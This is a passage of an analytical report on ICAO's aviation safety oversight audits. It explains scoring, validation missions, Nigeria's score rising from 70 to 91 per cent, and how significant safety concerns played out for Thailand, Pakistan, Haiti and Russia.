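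The contrast is sharpest in parts of Africa. In ICAO's Western and Central African region, the average for legislation was 82.6 per cent in 2024, nearly as high as the 84.5 per cent in Europe and the North Atlantic. For resolving safety issues, the African region averaged 35.7 per cent and the European one 70.5 per cent. Oversight in the two regions would look similar if only legislation were compared.

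Airworthiness had the highest average score of the audit areas in 2024, at 82.5 per cent, and accident investigation had the lowest, at 56.1. Air navigation services and aerodromes both averaged 66.4. ICAO suggests that these three areas may lag because it added them to the audits only in 2005. That can be only part of the explanation, since air navigation improved by 9.5 points over the decade and accident investigation by only 2.6. ICAO also reports that many states lack the laws, staff and money to investigate accidents properly.

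The average score has risen, but individual scores have moved a lot in both directions. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, it found that scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its audits help. But a 15-point fall suggests that the old score had been out of date for some time, unless the questions changed or the marking became stricter.

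ICAO's Global Aviation Safety Plan, its strategy for improving safety worldwide, has also set a target for states' scores. The expert group criticised this target as "one-size-fits all" because states face very different levels of risk. It suggested judging a state's score against the amount of traffic it handles or the number of airlines it oversees. A score of 70 per cent might be tolerable in a country with two small airlines, but the same gaps in oversight would endanger far more people in a country with fifty.

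## Carrying out the audit and closing its findings

ICAO audited Nigeria from 30 August to 11 September 2023 and gave it a score of 70.12 per cent. In April 2026 another ICAO team spent eight days there on a validation mission, which checks whether a state has corrected the problems found in an earlier audit. The score rose to 91.30 per cent, but the two scores are harder to compare than they look because the second team did not repeat the audit.

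### Choosing a state and preparing the visit

ICAO plans its visits once a year. *Internal Audit Report on The Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021), a review by ICAO's own oversight office, describes the spreadsheet that staff use to compare states. The spreadsheet includes each state's score, the date of its last audit, earlier postponements, air traffic, accidents and general indicators of how well it is governed. ICAO's regional offices add what they know, and partners such as the FAA share information from their own inspections. ICAO also spreads its visits across regions, so it may audit a state before a riskier one in another region.

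ICAO is more likely to audit a state again if the last audit was long ago or if there has been a big change, such as a reorganisation of the state's aviation authority. If the state reports good progress on its audit findings, ICAO may send a validation mission instead.

An audit does not always cover all eight audit areas. Jackson found that the average audit covered 4.4 of them in 2016 and 6.8 by 2019. Fewer than half the audits from 2016 to 2020 included aerodromes, mainly because ICAO lacked experts or people who spoke the right language. One state complained that its progress in accident investigation would not count towards its score because ICAO could not find a specialist in that area for the visit.

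Before the visit, the state assesses itself. ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), a set of training slides covering the fifth edition of the audit manual, lists what each state must keep up to date on ICAO's online platform: a description of its aviation industry, a report on how far it complies with ICAO's standards, and its own answers to the protocol questions, with evidence. ICAO uses these answers to decide where to go and what to examine, but they do not change the score.

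If a state's answers contradict other information, ICAO can send it a mandatory information request. The state normally has a month to reply. If it does not, ICAO marks the relevant questions as not satisfactory, which can lower the state's score without a visit.

A technical officer from ICAO's headquarters always leads the audit team. In 2021 only five people there were qualified to lead one. The rest of the team are specialists in the areas under audit, and their number depends on the scope of the visit and the complexity of the country's aviation system. ICAO does not send auditors to their own country, or regional staff to audit a state in their own region. Trainees often come too. After an audit in late 2019 with five auditors and four trainees, the state commented on the extra burden.

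### From the visit to the corrective action plan

Most audits last about 13 days, as Nigeria's did, though those of China and the United States in 2024 took 15. Auditors don't accept an explanation without records to support it, an approach ICAO sums up as "Show me." To check whether an authority inspects its country's airports, for example, they might interview the head of the relevant department, ask for this year's inspection plan, and then pick a few airports and ask for their files. The files should show that an inspector visited, what they found and whether the airport fixed any problems.

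Of the 790 questions in the 2020 edition, 525 require this kind of work in the country, and the auditors can answer the other 265 from documents alone. Even on site, they see only a sample of the files, and the authority has had months to prepare.

The team hands over its draft findings before it leaves. The steps after that have fixed deadlines, some from the 2023 edition of the manual and the rest from the 2011 edition:

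| Step | Deadline | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO sends the state a draft report | 90 days after the visit | 2011 |
| The state comments on the draft | 45 days after receiving it | 2011 |
| ICAO sends the final report | 165 days after the visit | 2011 |
| The state submits its corrective action plans | 45 days after the final report | 2023 |
| ICAO assesses the plans | 60 days | 2023 |
| The state revises any inadequate plans | 45 days | 2023 |
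| ICAO assesses the revised plans | 60 days | 2023 |

If both sides use all the time they have, 375 days pass between the end of the visit and ICAO's verdict on the revised plans. But the state can begin drafting its plans when the draft report arrives, and it can correct problems before ICAO has accepted the plans, although it may have to change its approach if ICAO finds a plan inadequate.

Each finding needs its own corrective action plan, which has to remove the cause of the deficiency. If the auditors found that nobody had inspected an airport for two years because the authority had no aerodrome inspectors, the plan would have to provide for hiring and training inspectors and giving them a schedule, not just for one inspection by a borrowed expert. ICAO tells the state whether each plan addresses the finding fully, partly or not at all. ICAO's regional office then follows the work and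 tells headquarters when the state seems ready for a validation.

### Three ways to change a score

ICAO changes the marks after an audit, a validation mission or an off-site validation, in which its experts check documents without travelling. A higher score means something different in each case:

| Activity | What ICAO examines | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
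| Full audit | All questions that apply to the state, whatever their previous marks | How well the oversight system works now, including any decline | Whether the files outside the sample are as good |
| Validation mission | Earlier findings that the state says it has corrected | Whether the corrections exist and inspectors are applying them | Whether the state still meets the requirements it met at the last audit |
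| Off-site validation | Documents on earlier findings, mainly about laws, regulations and procedures | Whether the state has adopted an adequate text | Whether anyone follows it |

Some audits are narrower than the table suggests. A focused audit covers a single area or only the priority questions. A follow-up audit leaves out the questions the state passed last time, so, like a validation mission, it would miss any decline in those areas.

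A state qualifies for a validation mission when it has reported carrying out about 75 per cent of its corrective action plans in an audit area and has uploaded all the evidence for them. Those plans must also fully address the findings they respond to. The visiting team collects more evidence and proposes new marks, and headquarters staff decide whether to accept the marks.

The off-site check is cheaper, but it cannot close most findings in critical elements 6 to 8, which cover licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. For these, ICAO must send a team or interview officials by video. This restriction is sensible, because an expert can assess a new regulation from Montréal, but even a well-written inspection procedure does not show that inspections take place.

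Jackson observed that states accept validations more readily than audits because a validation can only raise their score or leave it the same. This is true of the ordinary procedure for closing findings, but a mandatory information request, which ICAO handles as an off-site validation, can lower a score.

### How Nigeria's score rose from 70 to 91 per cent

Nigeria's validation mission ran from 15 to 22 April 2026, 31 months after the audit, with some of the team working remotely. Its leader, Jerome Patoreaux, said the team would collect and evaluate evidence of Nigeria's progress on its corrective action plans from 2023, according to allAfrica's *ICAO Begins On-Site Safety Audit, As NCAA Presents Safety Oversight Systems* (2026). The mission therefore re-examined questions that Nigeria had failed, not the 70 per cent it had passed.

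Chris Najomo, the head of Nigeria's aviation authority, said that since the audit more than 100 inspectors had trained in Italy and Dubai on special authorisations, and some were getting practical training under an agreement with Rwanda's authority. His authority had also introduced software for pilot licensing and medical checks, but it would not be fully operational until May, after the mission had left.

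The largest reported improvement was in aerodromes, where the score rose from roughly 57.6 to 95.16 per cent, according to Nigerian Tribune's *NCAA fortifies aerodrome certification oversight, trains inspectors* (2026). If the higher score represents satisfactory marks on 118 of 124 applicable questions, Nigeria had about 53 aerodrome findings before the mission and six afterwards. Five of its international airports now hold certificates. The mission could check the files behind those certificates, but only later visits can show whether the authority keeps inspecting the airports.

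CAPA's *Nigeria records 91.45% effective implementation following ICAO mission* (2026) gave a provisional overall figure of 91.45 per cent. Premium Times (2026) reported that ICAO's audit section still had to validate the results, and the later figure was 91.30 per cent. The 0.15-point drop is about the weight of one question, so headquarters may have rejected one of the team's proposed marks.

Both figures would fit a list of 690 applicable questions, of which 631 were satisfactory at first and 630 after the review. The calculation below uses that list to compare the mission with a new audit. The last row is hypothetical and assumes that Nigeria would now fail 35 of the questions it passed in 2023, perhaps because some experienced inspectors have left.

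| | Satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, 2023 | 484 | 206 | 70.1% |
| After the validation mission, 2026 | 630 | 60 | 91.3% |
| A fresh audit, if 35 earlier passes had lapsed | 595 | 95 | 86.2% |

Whatever the true number of questions, a rise from 70.12 to 91.30 per cent means that Nigeria closed about 71 per cent of its findings, unless other marks changed too. That is a substantial achievement, but the 2026 score combines recent evidence about corrected failures with evidence from 2023 or earlier about everything else. A fresh audit might produce a score of about 91 per cent or a lower one, as in the last row. It would also have to include the new questions on safety management.

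ICAO sometimes audits a state soon after a validation. It sent an audit team to Oman in January 2024, about two months after a validation mission there.

The mission checked what Nigeria had done about its own deficiencies, and ICAO does not certify airlines. But Nigeria's aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, said of the result that the country's aviation agencies and airlines had all passed an audit and that ICAO's findings certified them as safe (Kasim, 2026, *Keyamo*). The team also raised a significant safety concern, ICAO's warning of an immediate danger, which has since been closed (Omobola, 2026, *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA*). The minister now wants a score of at least 99 per cent and has asked officials to deal with the outstanding questions on air navigation. To reach that score, Nigeria would have to close nearly nine in ten of its remaining findings.

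### Safeguards and ICAO's internal audit

ICAO tries to ensure that any audit team would give a state the same marks. Candidate auditors take an online course and then train on real visits under an experienced auditor. Since late 2021 they have also taken a course to prepare for these visits, and ICAO says more of them now pass the final assessment. Qualified auditors must take part in at least one activity every 18 months or have refresher training before their next one.

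Headquarters reviews the teams' marks and sometimes reverses them. The audit office has been certified since 2002 under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and outside assessors check that it follows and improves its own procedures. Certification is useful evidence of consistency, but it doesn't show that the auditors are asking the right questions.

A state that disagrees with a finding can offer more evidence during the visit or object when it comments on the draft report, but ICAO itself decides whether the finding stands. States seem fairly content with this, as 94 per cent of their feedback on activities from 2022 to 2024 was positive. That is weak evidence that the findings are accurate, because a state may prefer a lenient auditor.

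Jackson's internal audit found the procedures well designed and effectively implemented, and gave the process the second-best of four ratings, "Some Improvement Needed". It did not assess the audit method, so the rating does not show that ICAO's scores measure states' oversight accurately.

According to the review, funding was the most significant risk. From 2017 to 2019, ICAO's regular budget paid for only 65 per cent of the programme's non-staff costs. The rest came from sources ICAO could not count on, such as money left over from earlier budgets. The regular budget also provided nothing for maintaining the online platform where states submit their evidence.

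There was also a backlog of 36,407 open corrective action plans in June 2021. ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of them, and states had changed another 15,110 since ICAO assessed them. States considered 11,097 plans complete, but ICAO did not have the staff to validate them all promptly. An old score can therefore be too low as well as too high. Regional offices told Jackson that some states were frustrated because they had done the work and their scores had not changed.

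Jackson also criticised ICAO for measuring its success against targets for the number of visits and reports rather than by what the programme achieved. ICAO accepted this point and the review's other recommendations, including one to set a maximum interval between audits.

### How an audit can mislead

Authorities know the audit questions in advance, so they can write their documents to fit them. ICAO has found this in air navigation, where inspectors' manuals often mirror the protocol questions instead of explaining what to inspect, how to inspect it and how to file the results. Such a manual looks good in an audit but is little help to an inspector at a control tower. Auditors who visit the country can ask for inspectors' completed checklists, and they must catch at least some cases, since ICAO reports the problem. An expert who sees only the manual is less likely to notice it.

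Rehearsal for an audit is harder to judge. In February 2026 a team from ICAO's regional office visited Nigeria to help it prepare for the April mission (Eze, 2026, *Nigeria Makes Progress at Technical Mission Organised by ICAO in West/Central Africa*). Nigeria's authority attributes its higher score partly to better "evidence management". Such preparation can lead to real improvements, and good records are part of good oversight. But some of the increase may reflect better filing of work the authority was already doing, and the April mission took place when the authority was best prepared.

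The gaps between audits are a bigger problem. ICAO carried out 36 audits from 2022 to 2024, not counting a few focused ones. At twelve a year, it would need 16 years to audit all 193 members. In 2021 about a third of states had not had an audit or validation for more than five years, and Jackson questioned whether their scores were still accurate. Validation missions do not solve this, because they collect new evidence only on the points where a state has failed before.

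Long gaps also make postponement attractive, because a state whose oversight has declined keeps its old score until auditors return. A state needs a compelling reason, such as an earthquake, war or civil unrest, to change the date in the last 90 days before an audit or the last 60 before a validation. ICAO can escalate if a state keeps postponing, but it does not issue a significant safety concern solely because of a postponement. So it would need some evidence of danger to issue one, and such evidence is difficult to obtain about a state that keeps auditors out.

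Auditors borrowed from national authorities may be less of a problem than they first appear, since they made up 34 of the 116 people on ICAO's roster in March 2021, and about half the roster worked for ICAO itself. But ICAO's regional staff can have a conflict of interest too. Regional offices help states fix the problems found in audits and have targets for raising the scores in their region. Their staff may also serve on the teams that validate the fixes. Two of the three validation missions Jackson looked at included someone from the regional office responsible for the state.

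To guard against this, ICAO chooses a team leader from outside the region and leaves the final decision to headquarters. It also adopted a formal conflict-of-interest policy in April 2021. Headquarters can overrule a generous mark that the evidence does not support. But headquarters relies largely on the files the team collected, so it may not notice if a team member from the region chose the most favourable ones.

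## Flagging a significant safety concern, and what it costs the state

Under the ordinary procedure, a state and ICAO can take more than a year to agree on how to correct a finding. That is too slow if, for example, an airline is flying passengers abroad and nobody has checked its maintenance. For such cases ICAO has a faster procedure, the significant safety concern (SSC). If the state does not deal with the danger within 90 days, ICAO marks it with a red flag on its public website.

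### What counts as a significant safety concern

ICAO defines an SSC in one long sentence with three conditions, and a deficiency must meet all of them:

- The state lets the holder of an approval use it. The holder might be an airline with an operator certificate, a licensed pilot or a repair shop.
- The holder does not meet the minimum requirements. These come from the state's own rules and the standards in ICAO's Annexes, so a departure from a recommended practice is not enough.
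- The result is an immediate risk to international aviation. A problem that may become dangerous in five years, such as a shortage of trainee inspectors, does not qualify.

Suppose ICAO's auditors find in Aerocivil's files that the Bogotá airline had no proper arrangements for maintaining its aircraft when it received its certificate. The airline flies to Santiago every day, so the case meets all three conditions. If instead Aerocivil had no written procedure for issuing certificates, but the file showed that its inspectors had made every necessary check on this airline, the auditors would record the deficiency as a finding, but it would not justify an SSC.

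ICAO's public explanation of a significant safety concern (SSC) is milder than its definition. Dawn's *Pakistan asked to resolve pilot licensing issue* reports ICAO's explanation that an SSC means the state's oversight is insufficient, and does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency. The two statements are compatible if ICAO treats insufficient oversight of an airline as an immediate risk. The airline may be safe, but neither its own regulator nor the countries it flies to have good grounds for thinking so.

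A low score does not produce an SSC by itself, because the score counts unsatisfactory answers of every kind. A state could score 40 per cent because it cannot investigate accidents, never reports its differences from ICAO's standards and has hardly any manuals, and still have no SSC if its only airline meets the minimum requirements. A state with a good score can also have an SSC, because a single bad practice is enough. The ICAO mission that raised Nigeria's score to 91.30 per cent also identified an SSC there, and Russia had a score of 80.69 per cent when it received one.

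Low audit scores and significant safety concerns (SSCs) tend to have the same causes. An authority without qualified inspectors will do badly on many questions and is more likely to certify an airline it should have refused. But the priority score is a better warning of an SSC than the overall score.

### From preliminary concern to red flag

The procedure has six steps:

1. ICAO's auditors or headquarters staff find evidence of a danger and put a preliminary concern to the state.
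2. The state replies. It can show that the auditors are mistaken, or that it has already removed the danger.
3. A committee at ICAO, the SSC Validation Committee, decides whether to confirm the concern.
4. If it does, ICAO notifies the state and posts the concern on a secure website that all member states can read. Their authorities also get the technical details.
5. If the concern remains unresolved after 90 days, ICAO posts it on its public website, with a standard description in place of the details.
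6. The committee lifts the concern when it is satisfied that the immediate risk has gone.

ICAO does not need to have a team in the country. The Thai case began with an audit, while the Russian one began with a mandatory information request:

| | Thailand, 2015 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO gathers evidence | Audit in January | Information request on 28 March |
| Committee gives a last chance | – | 26 May |
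| ICAO issues the SSC | 13 February | 15 June |
| 90-day period ends | 14 May | 14 September |
| ICAO posts the SSC publicly | June | September |

Russia received its significant safety concern (SSC) 79 days after the information request. Under the ordinary procedure, ICAO would still have been within its 90-day limit for sending a draft report.

The test for lifting an SSC is also narrower than the test for closing a finding. ICAO lifted Haiti's in 2019 after the committee determined that the country's corrective actions "had resolved the immediate risk", according to ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019). In principle, a state could remove the immediate risk quickly by suspending the airlines it had not checked properly, which would give it time to hire inspectors and rewrite its procedures. A government may be unwilling to suspend them if one is the national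 carrier.

### Article 54(j) and the Council

The ICAO Council has a separate and much older power to report states. Article 54(j) of the Chicago Convention requires it to tell all member states about any infraction of the Convention and any failure to carry out the Council's recommendations or determinations. Under Article 54(k), it must also report an infraction to the Assembly if the state fails to take appropriate action within a reasonable time after being notified.

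In 2004, ICAO's Assembly asked for a procedure for using Article 54(j) against states with serious failings in safety oversight. ICAO's *Procedure for Transparency and Disclosure* (2005) contains a draft, in which reporting a state to all other states is a last resort. ICAO's staff would first discuss the problem with the state and offer help. If that failed, they would take the case to the Council, which would consider it in a closed meeting where the state could take part but not vote. The Council could then give the state a deadline to explain itself, correct the problem or stop a particular activity, and would report it only if it did not comply.

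The draft also explains that a poor country with few qualified staff and a small amount of essential aviation would get help rather than a report, because a lack of resources alone is not a reason for one. The Council would be more likely to report a country that sells registrations for large aircraft operating thousands of miles away, where its officials could never inspect them.

To raise an SSC, an ICAO committee must decide that a certificate holder is creating an immediate danger, whereas an Article 54(j) report requires the governments on the Council to decide that another government has broken the treaty. The Council has been cautious about using this power, agreeing in 1999 that it might do so only where important considerations were at issue.

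Either measure can occur without the other. In 2025, for example, the ICAO Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for infractions involving interference with satellite navigation, as Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* reported. The interference endangers aircraft, but it does not meet the definition of an SSC because the problem is not an airline or pilot operating below minimum requirements.

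Views differ on how much discretion ICAO should have. The air-law scholar Paul Stephen Dempsey considers it a violation of Article 54(j) for ICAO to withhold serious audit concerns from other states, according to *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024). ICAO's current practice largely meets this objection, because every state learns of a confirmed SSC at once, without waiting for the Council.

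### Who acts on an SSC

An SSC does not ground any airline, because ICAO has no policing powers (The Star, *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming*, 2025). If ICAO issued an SSC about how Aerocivil certifies airlines, the Bogotá airline could still fly the next morning.

But Peru and Chile would have the notice too. Their duty to recognise Colombian certificates is conditional, and an SSC gives them strong grounds to question those certificates. Chile could turn the airline away, inspect its aircraft at every landing or send its own inspectors to Bogotá. According to ICAO's *Technical Commission Report* (2025), the 2025 Assembly urged states to check that every foreign airline flying in receives adequate oversight at home, and to act when necessary. States do not have to act, and one that badly needs the flights may do nothing.

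Private companies can respond too. An insurer might raise its premiums, a leasing company might hesitate to supply another aircraft, and a foreign airline might end a codeshare. Aquilina argues that bad publicity quickly affects a country's airlines and tourism, because passengers avoid places and airlines they think are unsafe. This is plausible, but the clearest reactions in the cases below came from governments.

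States could also use the Council's procedure for settling disputes, but Aquilina notes that none has ever done so over a failure to follow the Annexes. He would like to amend the Convention so that ICAO's Secretary General could bring such a case after an audit. No government wants to sue another over its inspectors, and the amendment would remove the need to, but states would have to agree to give ICAO a power over them that they have withheld since 1944.

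ICAO's latest work on enforcement is less ambitious. On 27 October 2026, it announced new legal guidance to improve compliance with the rules of the air, which govern how pilots fly. Article 12 of the Convention requires states to make sure aircraft follow these rules and to prosecute violators. If a Colombian pilot ignores an air traffic control instruction over Peru and then flies home, Peru may depend on Colombia to take action.

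ICAO found that states enforce the Rules of the Air inconsistently and often fail to coordinate, according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026). Its Legal Committee proposed a guidance document and an online platform through which one country could notify another of a suspected violation. States could respond with fines, civil actions or training as well as criminal prosecution. The Council still has to review the proposals. They may help authorities learn about violations abroad, but they do not change the procedure for significant safety concerns or let ICAO punish a state that ignores such a concern.

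### Thailand, 2015 to 2017

The aviation news service ch-aviation reported that Thailand had met only 21 of the 100 criteria inspected in ICAO's January 2015 audit. The problems included pilot licensing, airworthiness, airline oversight and how the Department of Civil Aviation granted operator certificates. ICAO rejected the department's first plan for correcting them. The department delivered a second shortly before the May deadline, but ICAO made the significant safety concern public in June.

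This came as a shock in Bangkok. The transport minister, Prajin Juntong, suggested that ICAO had agreed to keep the matter off its public website. Thai officials and airline executives told the *Bangkok Post* that his deputy had probably misunderstood what ICAO officials said to a Thai delegation in Montréal.

Other states acted before the public notice. During the first half of 2015, Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore, Australia and Cambodia restricted Thai charter operators or checked them more strictly. The airlines affected included NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X, which both depended on international flights. The secure notice to governments was evidently enough to prompt action, although some may have had concerns of their own.

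Thai Airways, the national carrier, kept its regular international flights. But it said that since February it had relied on the countries it flew to for oversight of its operations there, and that their authorities were auditing it and inspecting its aircraft more often. An established airline could tolerate these extra checks more easily than a new one that needed permission to open routes.

The FAA then made its own assessment and moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015, which ruled out new Thai flights to the United States. Thailand replaced the failing department with a new civil aviation authority and began recertifying its international airlines from scratch. ICAO lifted the SSC in October 2017, about 32 months after issuing it.

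The cost of the SSC alone is hard to estimate, and there is no good figure for it. The restrictions cost some airlines business, and the extra audits took staff time, but Thailand's tourist trade also depended on foreign airlines that the SSC did not affect. An estimate would have to separate the effects of ICAO's notice from those of decisions by the United States and Thailand's neighbours.

### Pakistan, 2020 to 2022

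In June 2020, a few weeks after a Pakistan International Airlines aircraft crashed in Karachi, the country's aviation minister told parliament that many Pakistani pilots held dubious licences. ICAO later issued a significant safety concern about the licensing process. In November, the newspaper Dawn reported that ICAO had reminded Pakistan that the concern was unresolved.

A licensing problem is especially awkward for other countries because it affects every pilot licensed by the same authority. Replacing an airline's managers or aircraft does not help if nobody can be sure that its captains passed their exams. Dawn reported that PIA had undergone an IATA safety audit in September, but an audit of one airline could not show whether Pakistan's authority had issued licences properly.

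The pilots' association warned that Pakistani aircraft and pilots were likely to be barred from 188 countries (Business Recorder, *Licensing and training*, 2020). It blamed the authority's negligence and said it had been raising the issue since June. The association had reasons to state the danger as strongly as possible, and a significant safety concern does not oblige any country to ban anyone.

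The most serious restriction came before ICAO flagged its significant safety concern (SSC). The European Union's aviation safety agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines' permission to fly to the EU from July 2020. In January 2022, after an audit, ICAO no longer saw an immediate risk and lifted the SSC, but the EU kept the airline out of this valuable market for nearly three more years, until November 2024. Other governments can use ICAO's findings and still decide for themselves when the danger has passed.

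The Pakistani case is therefore poor evidence of the harm an SSC causes, since the airline's losses in Europe would have occurred without one. But it suggests that foreign restrictions and an SSC can press a state to make the same reforms, because Pakistan had to repair its licensing system to satisfy either ICAO or the Europeans.

### Haiti, 2012 to 2019

ICAO issued an SSC about Haiti in December 2012 because of how the country certified airlines. Although ICAO defines an SSC as involving immediate danger, it did not announce that this one had been resolved until 25 October 2019, almost seven years later.

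Haiti had far fewer resources than Thailand. The January 2010 earthquake had devastated the capital, and the state was struggling to provide services far more basic than aviation inspection. Haiti probably also faced little commercial pressure to resolve the SSC, because most international passengers could arrive on foreign airlines, which held certificates from other countries and were not covered by it.

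Other long-running cases fit this explanation. Bhutan, Eritrea and five small Eastern Caribbean states, including Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Lucia, still had unresolved SSCs when ICAO lifted Haiti's, and all of them were still listed in November 2020. Tourism is vital to the Caribbean islands, but most tourists do not arrive on airlines certified there. An SSC may therefore have little effect on the islands' hotels, even though one could ruin a Thai charter airline.

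### Russia, from 2022

Russia's case is the best documented. It is also the most disputed, because it involves a war, sanctions and thousands of lawful flights as well as an aviation authority.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines leased 515 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, from companies in Ireland, according to evidence from 19 Council members in ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). The aircraft were on the Irish and Bermudan registers. When the lessors demanded them back, the Russian government issued a decree that let airlines add them to the Russian register without proof that they had been removed from the old one. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said that Russia had transferred almost 800 aircraft and would not return them, because it would otherwise be left without aviation.

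Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state. The rule matters for safety because the state of registry issues the certificate of airworthiness and has other safety duties. Registering an aircraft twice puts the international validity of its certificate in doubt (ICAO, 2022).

The Council members also listed flights by aircraft without valid certificates. Aeroflot flew one Airbus A330 from Colombo to Moscow on 6 June, although Bermuda had suspended the aircraft's certificate on 2 March. Ural Airlines flew aircraft with suspended certificates to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan.

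In its information request, ICAO asked how Russia made sure that aircraft had left their previous registers, and Russia provided no evidence that they had. ICAO concluded that airlines were operating without valid certificates and without any assurance that the responsible state was overseeing the aircraft, and that this posed an immediate risk. On 22 June, a week after ICAO issued the SSC, a majority of the Council found that Russia had infringed the Convention. The Council asked the Secretary General to report the infractions to all states under Article 54(j) unless Russia quickly corrected them, and it referred the matter to the Assembly under Article 54(k).

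Russia rejected the concern from the start. TASS's *Russian Transport Ministry disproves ICAO flight safety concerns* reported the ministry's position that the aircraft were safe and that it was maintaining safety at a high level. Russia gave its arguments in full in a paper for the 2025 Assembly, the Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025):

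- ICAO acted for political reasons and did not send auditors to Russia. Its last full audit, in 2014–2015, had produced a score of 80.69 per cent and no SSC.
- The public flag covers the whole of airworthiness, although thousands of Russian civil aircraft have only one registration. Russia says that ICAO's Secretary General acknowledged this in 2022.
- Russia's airworthiness score was 77.4 per cent, above the 75 per cent target in ICAO's safety plan.
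- Russia had an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–2024, compared with 2.0 for ICAO's members.
- Double registration resulted from what Russia regards as illegal Western sanctions.

The complaint that the flag is too broad is reasonable. The public website shows that ICAO has a concern about airworthiness, but not that the problem is double registration. A more precise description would be fairer to Russia and more useful to passengers.

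The scores are a weaker defence, because an old audit or a good average doesn't show that a particular aircraft has a valid certificate. The accident rate covers the whole fleet and includes more than two years before the decree, so it is weak evidence about the double-registered aircraft. ICAO could find out whether an aircraft was on two registers without visiting Moscow, because Ireland and Bermuda published lists and Russia's decree openly permitted double registration. Sanctions may explain why Russia wanted to keep the aircraft, but they don't settle who is responsible for one that lands in Tajikistan.

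The accusation of political motives is harder to dismiss completely. The Council condemned the invasion in February 2022 and asked ICAO's staff in March to look into the registrations, so governments that opposed Russia were involved before the SSC committee reached its conclusion. ICAO might have moved more slowly against a friendlier state. But the evidence that Russia let airlines fly these aircraft without valid certificates does not depend on anyone's motives, and Russia could have answered the information request with deregistration records if it had them.

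### How the Assembly dealt with Russia

The 2022 Assembly endorsed the Council's findings in Resolution A41-2. ICAO's *Condemnation of Russian Federation* (2023) reproduces a resolution that cites the significant safety concern alongside the violation of Ukraine's airspace, so a technical finding became part of a wider political condemnation. Russia could criticize this more easily than a complaint about aircraft registration alone.

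In 2025 Russia asked the Assembly to rescind the resolution and to tell the Council to prevent the "politicization" of SSCs. It also wanted relief from sanctions on aircraft parts and overflights, as The Kyiv Independent's *Russia cites air safety in bid to lift international aviation sanctions* reported. The Council said Russia had done nothing to correct the violations and recommended keeping the resolution in place, according to *Ukraine calls on ICAO to increase pressure on Russia* from Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency.

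The ICAO Assembly overwhelmingly backed a new resolution against Russia over satellite navigation, and Russia failed to regain its seat on the Council. It got 87 votes and needed 93 (Hayes, 2025, *Russia Doesn't Retain Seat on ICAO Council*). The significant safety concern was still in force in September 2025, more than three years after ICAO issued it.

Those 87 votes may also help explain why the flag has had limited effect. The vote was for a Council seat, not on aircraft registration, but it shows that many governments were not prepared to isolate Russia within ICAO. Russian airlines can keep flying to countries that accept them, if necessary in aircraft registered only in Russia. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war, so they had few flights left to restrict when ICAO issued the SSC.

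Cases like this also take up the time of ICAO's governing bodies. Michal Gill, ICAO's director of legal affairs, said in September 2026 that governments increasingly asked the Council and Assembly to resolve geopolitical disputes. He called this a distraction from developing common standards (CAPA, *ICAO director of legal affairs*, 2026).

### When an SSC leads to repairs

The four cases had very different results:

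| | Thailand | Pakistan | Haiti | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Airline certification and oversight | Pilot licensing | Airline certification | Double registration of aircraft |
| Time in force | About 32 months | At least 14 months | About 82 months | At least 39 months |
| Foreign restrictions | Asian countries and Australia restricted or checked airlines; US Category 2 | EU suspension of PIA, before the SSC | Probably few flights to restrict | Western bans because of the war, before the SSC |
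| Outcome | New authority; airlines certified again | SSC lifted after an audit | SSC lifted after corrective action | Unresolved in September 2025 |

Thailand and Pakistan had airlines with valuable routes to countries that were willing to restrict those airlines. This gave the airlines reason to lobby for better oversight, as a Category 2 rating does. The pressure is much weaker when foreign airlines carry most of the traffic, as in many small countries.

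A government also has to be able to correct the deficiencies. Thailand had the money and staff to set up a new authority, and it still took more than two and a half years. Haiti's authority had to make similar improvements with far fewer resources. Stronger restrictions on Haitian airlines might have protected passengers abroad, but they would not have helped the authority train inspectors. Aquilina reports Dempsey's view that economic coercion is not enough for states that lack the means to comply, and ICAO's Assembly has said that many developing countries cannot correct their deficiencies without help.

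Russia had the administrative capacity to stop double-registering aircraft. It chose not to because compliance would have meant returning or buying hundreds of aircraft, and its own minister said it could not do without them. The significant safety concern did little extra harm by comparison, since Russian airlines had already lost most of their Western routes because of the war.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and in three of them other governments imposed restrictions for reasons of their own. But they show that an SSC can remain in place for years while the airlines concerned keep flying. When that happens, passengers depend on destination countries to read ICAO's notice and decide whether to let the aircraft in.

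## Publishing the results or keeping them confidential

When ICAO began its voluntary assessments in 1996, only the assessed state received the full report. Other members got a summary of where that state departed from ICAO's standards. Today anyone can look up a state's audit score online. The change took about twelve years, and many governments opposed the last part of it.

### From confidential reports to public scores

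ICAO at first kept the full results confidential so that states would trust its auditors, as Blumenkron (2009) explains in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, a law thesis from McGill University. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended fuller summaries so that governments could judge each other's oversight. They wanted the audited state to have reasonable time to correct its deficiencies first.

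At the 1998 Assembly, 37 European states, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Bolivia asked for more disclosure. Fifty-three African states supported mandatory audits, but their paper described the findings as confidential. The Assembly agreed on "greater transparency and increased disclosure" without deciding how much, and urged states to use the results only for safety purposes.

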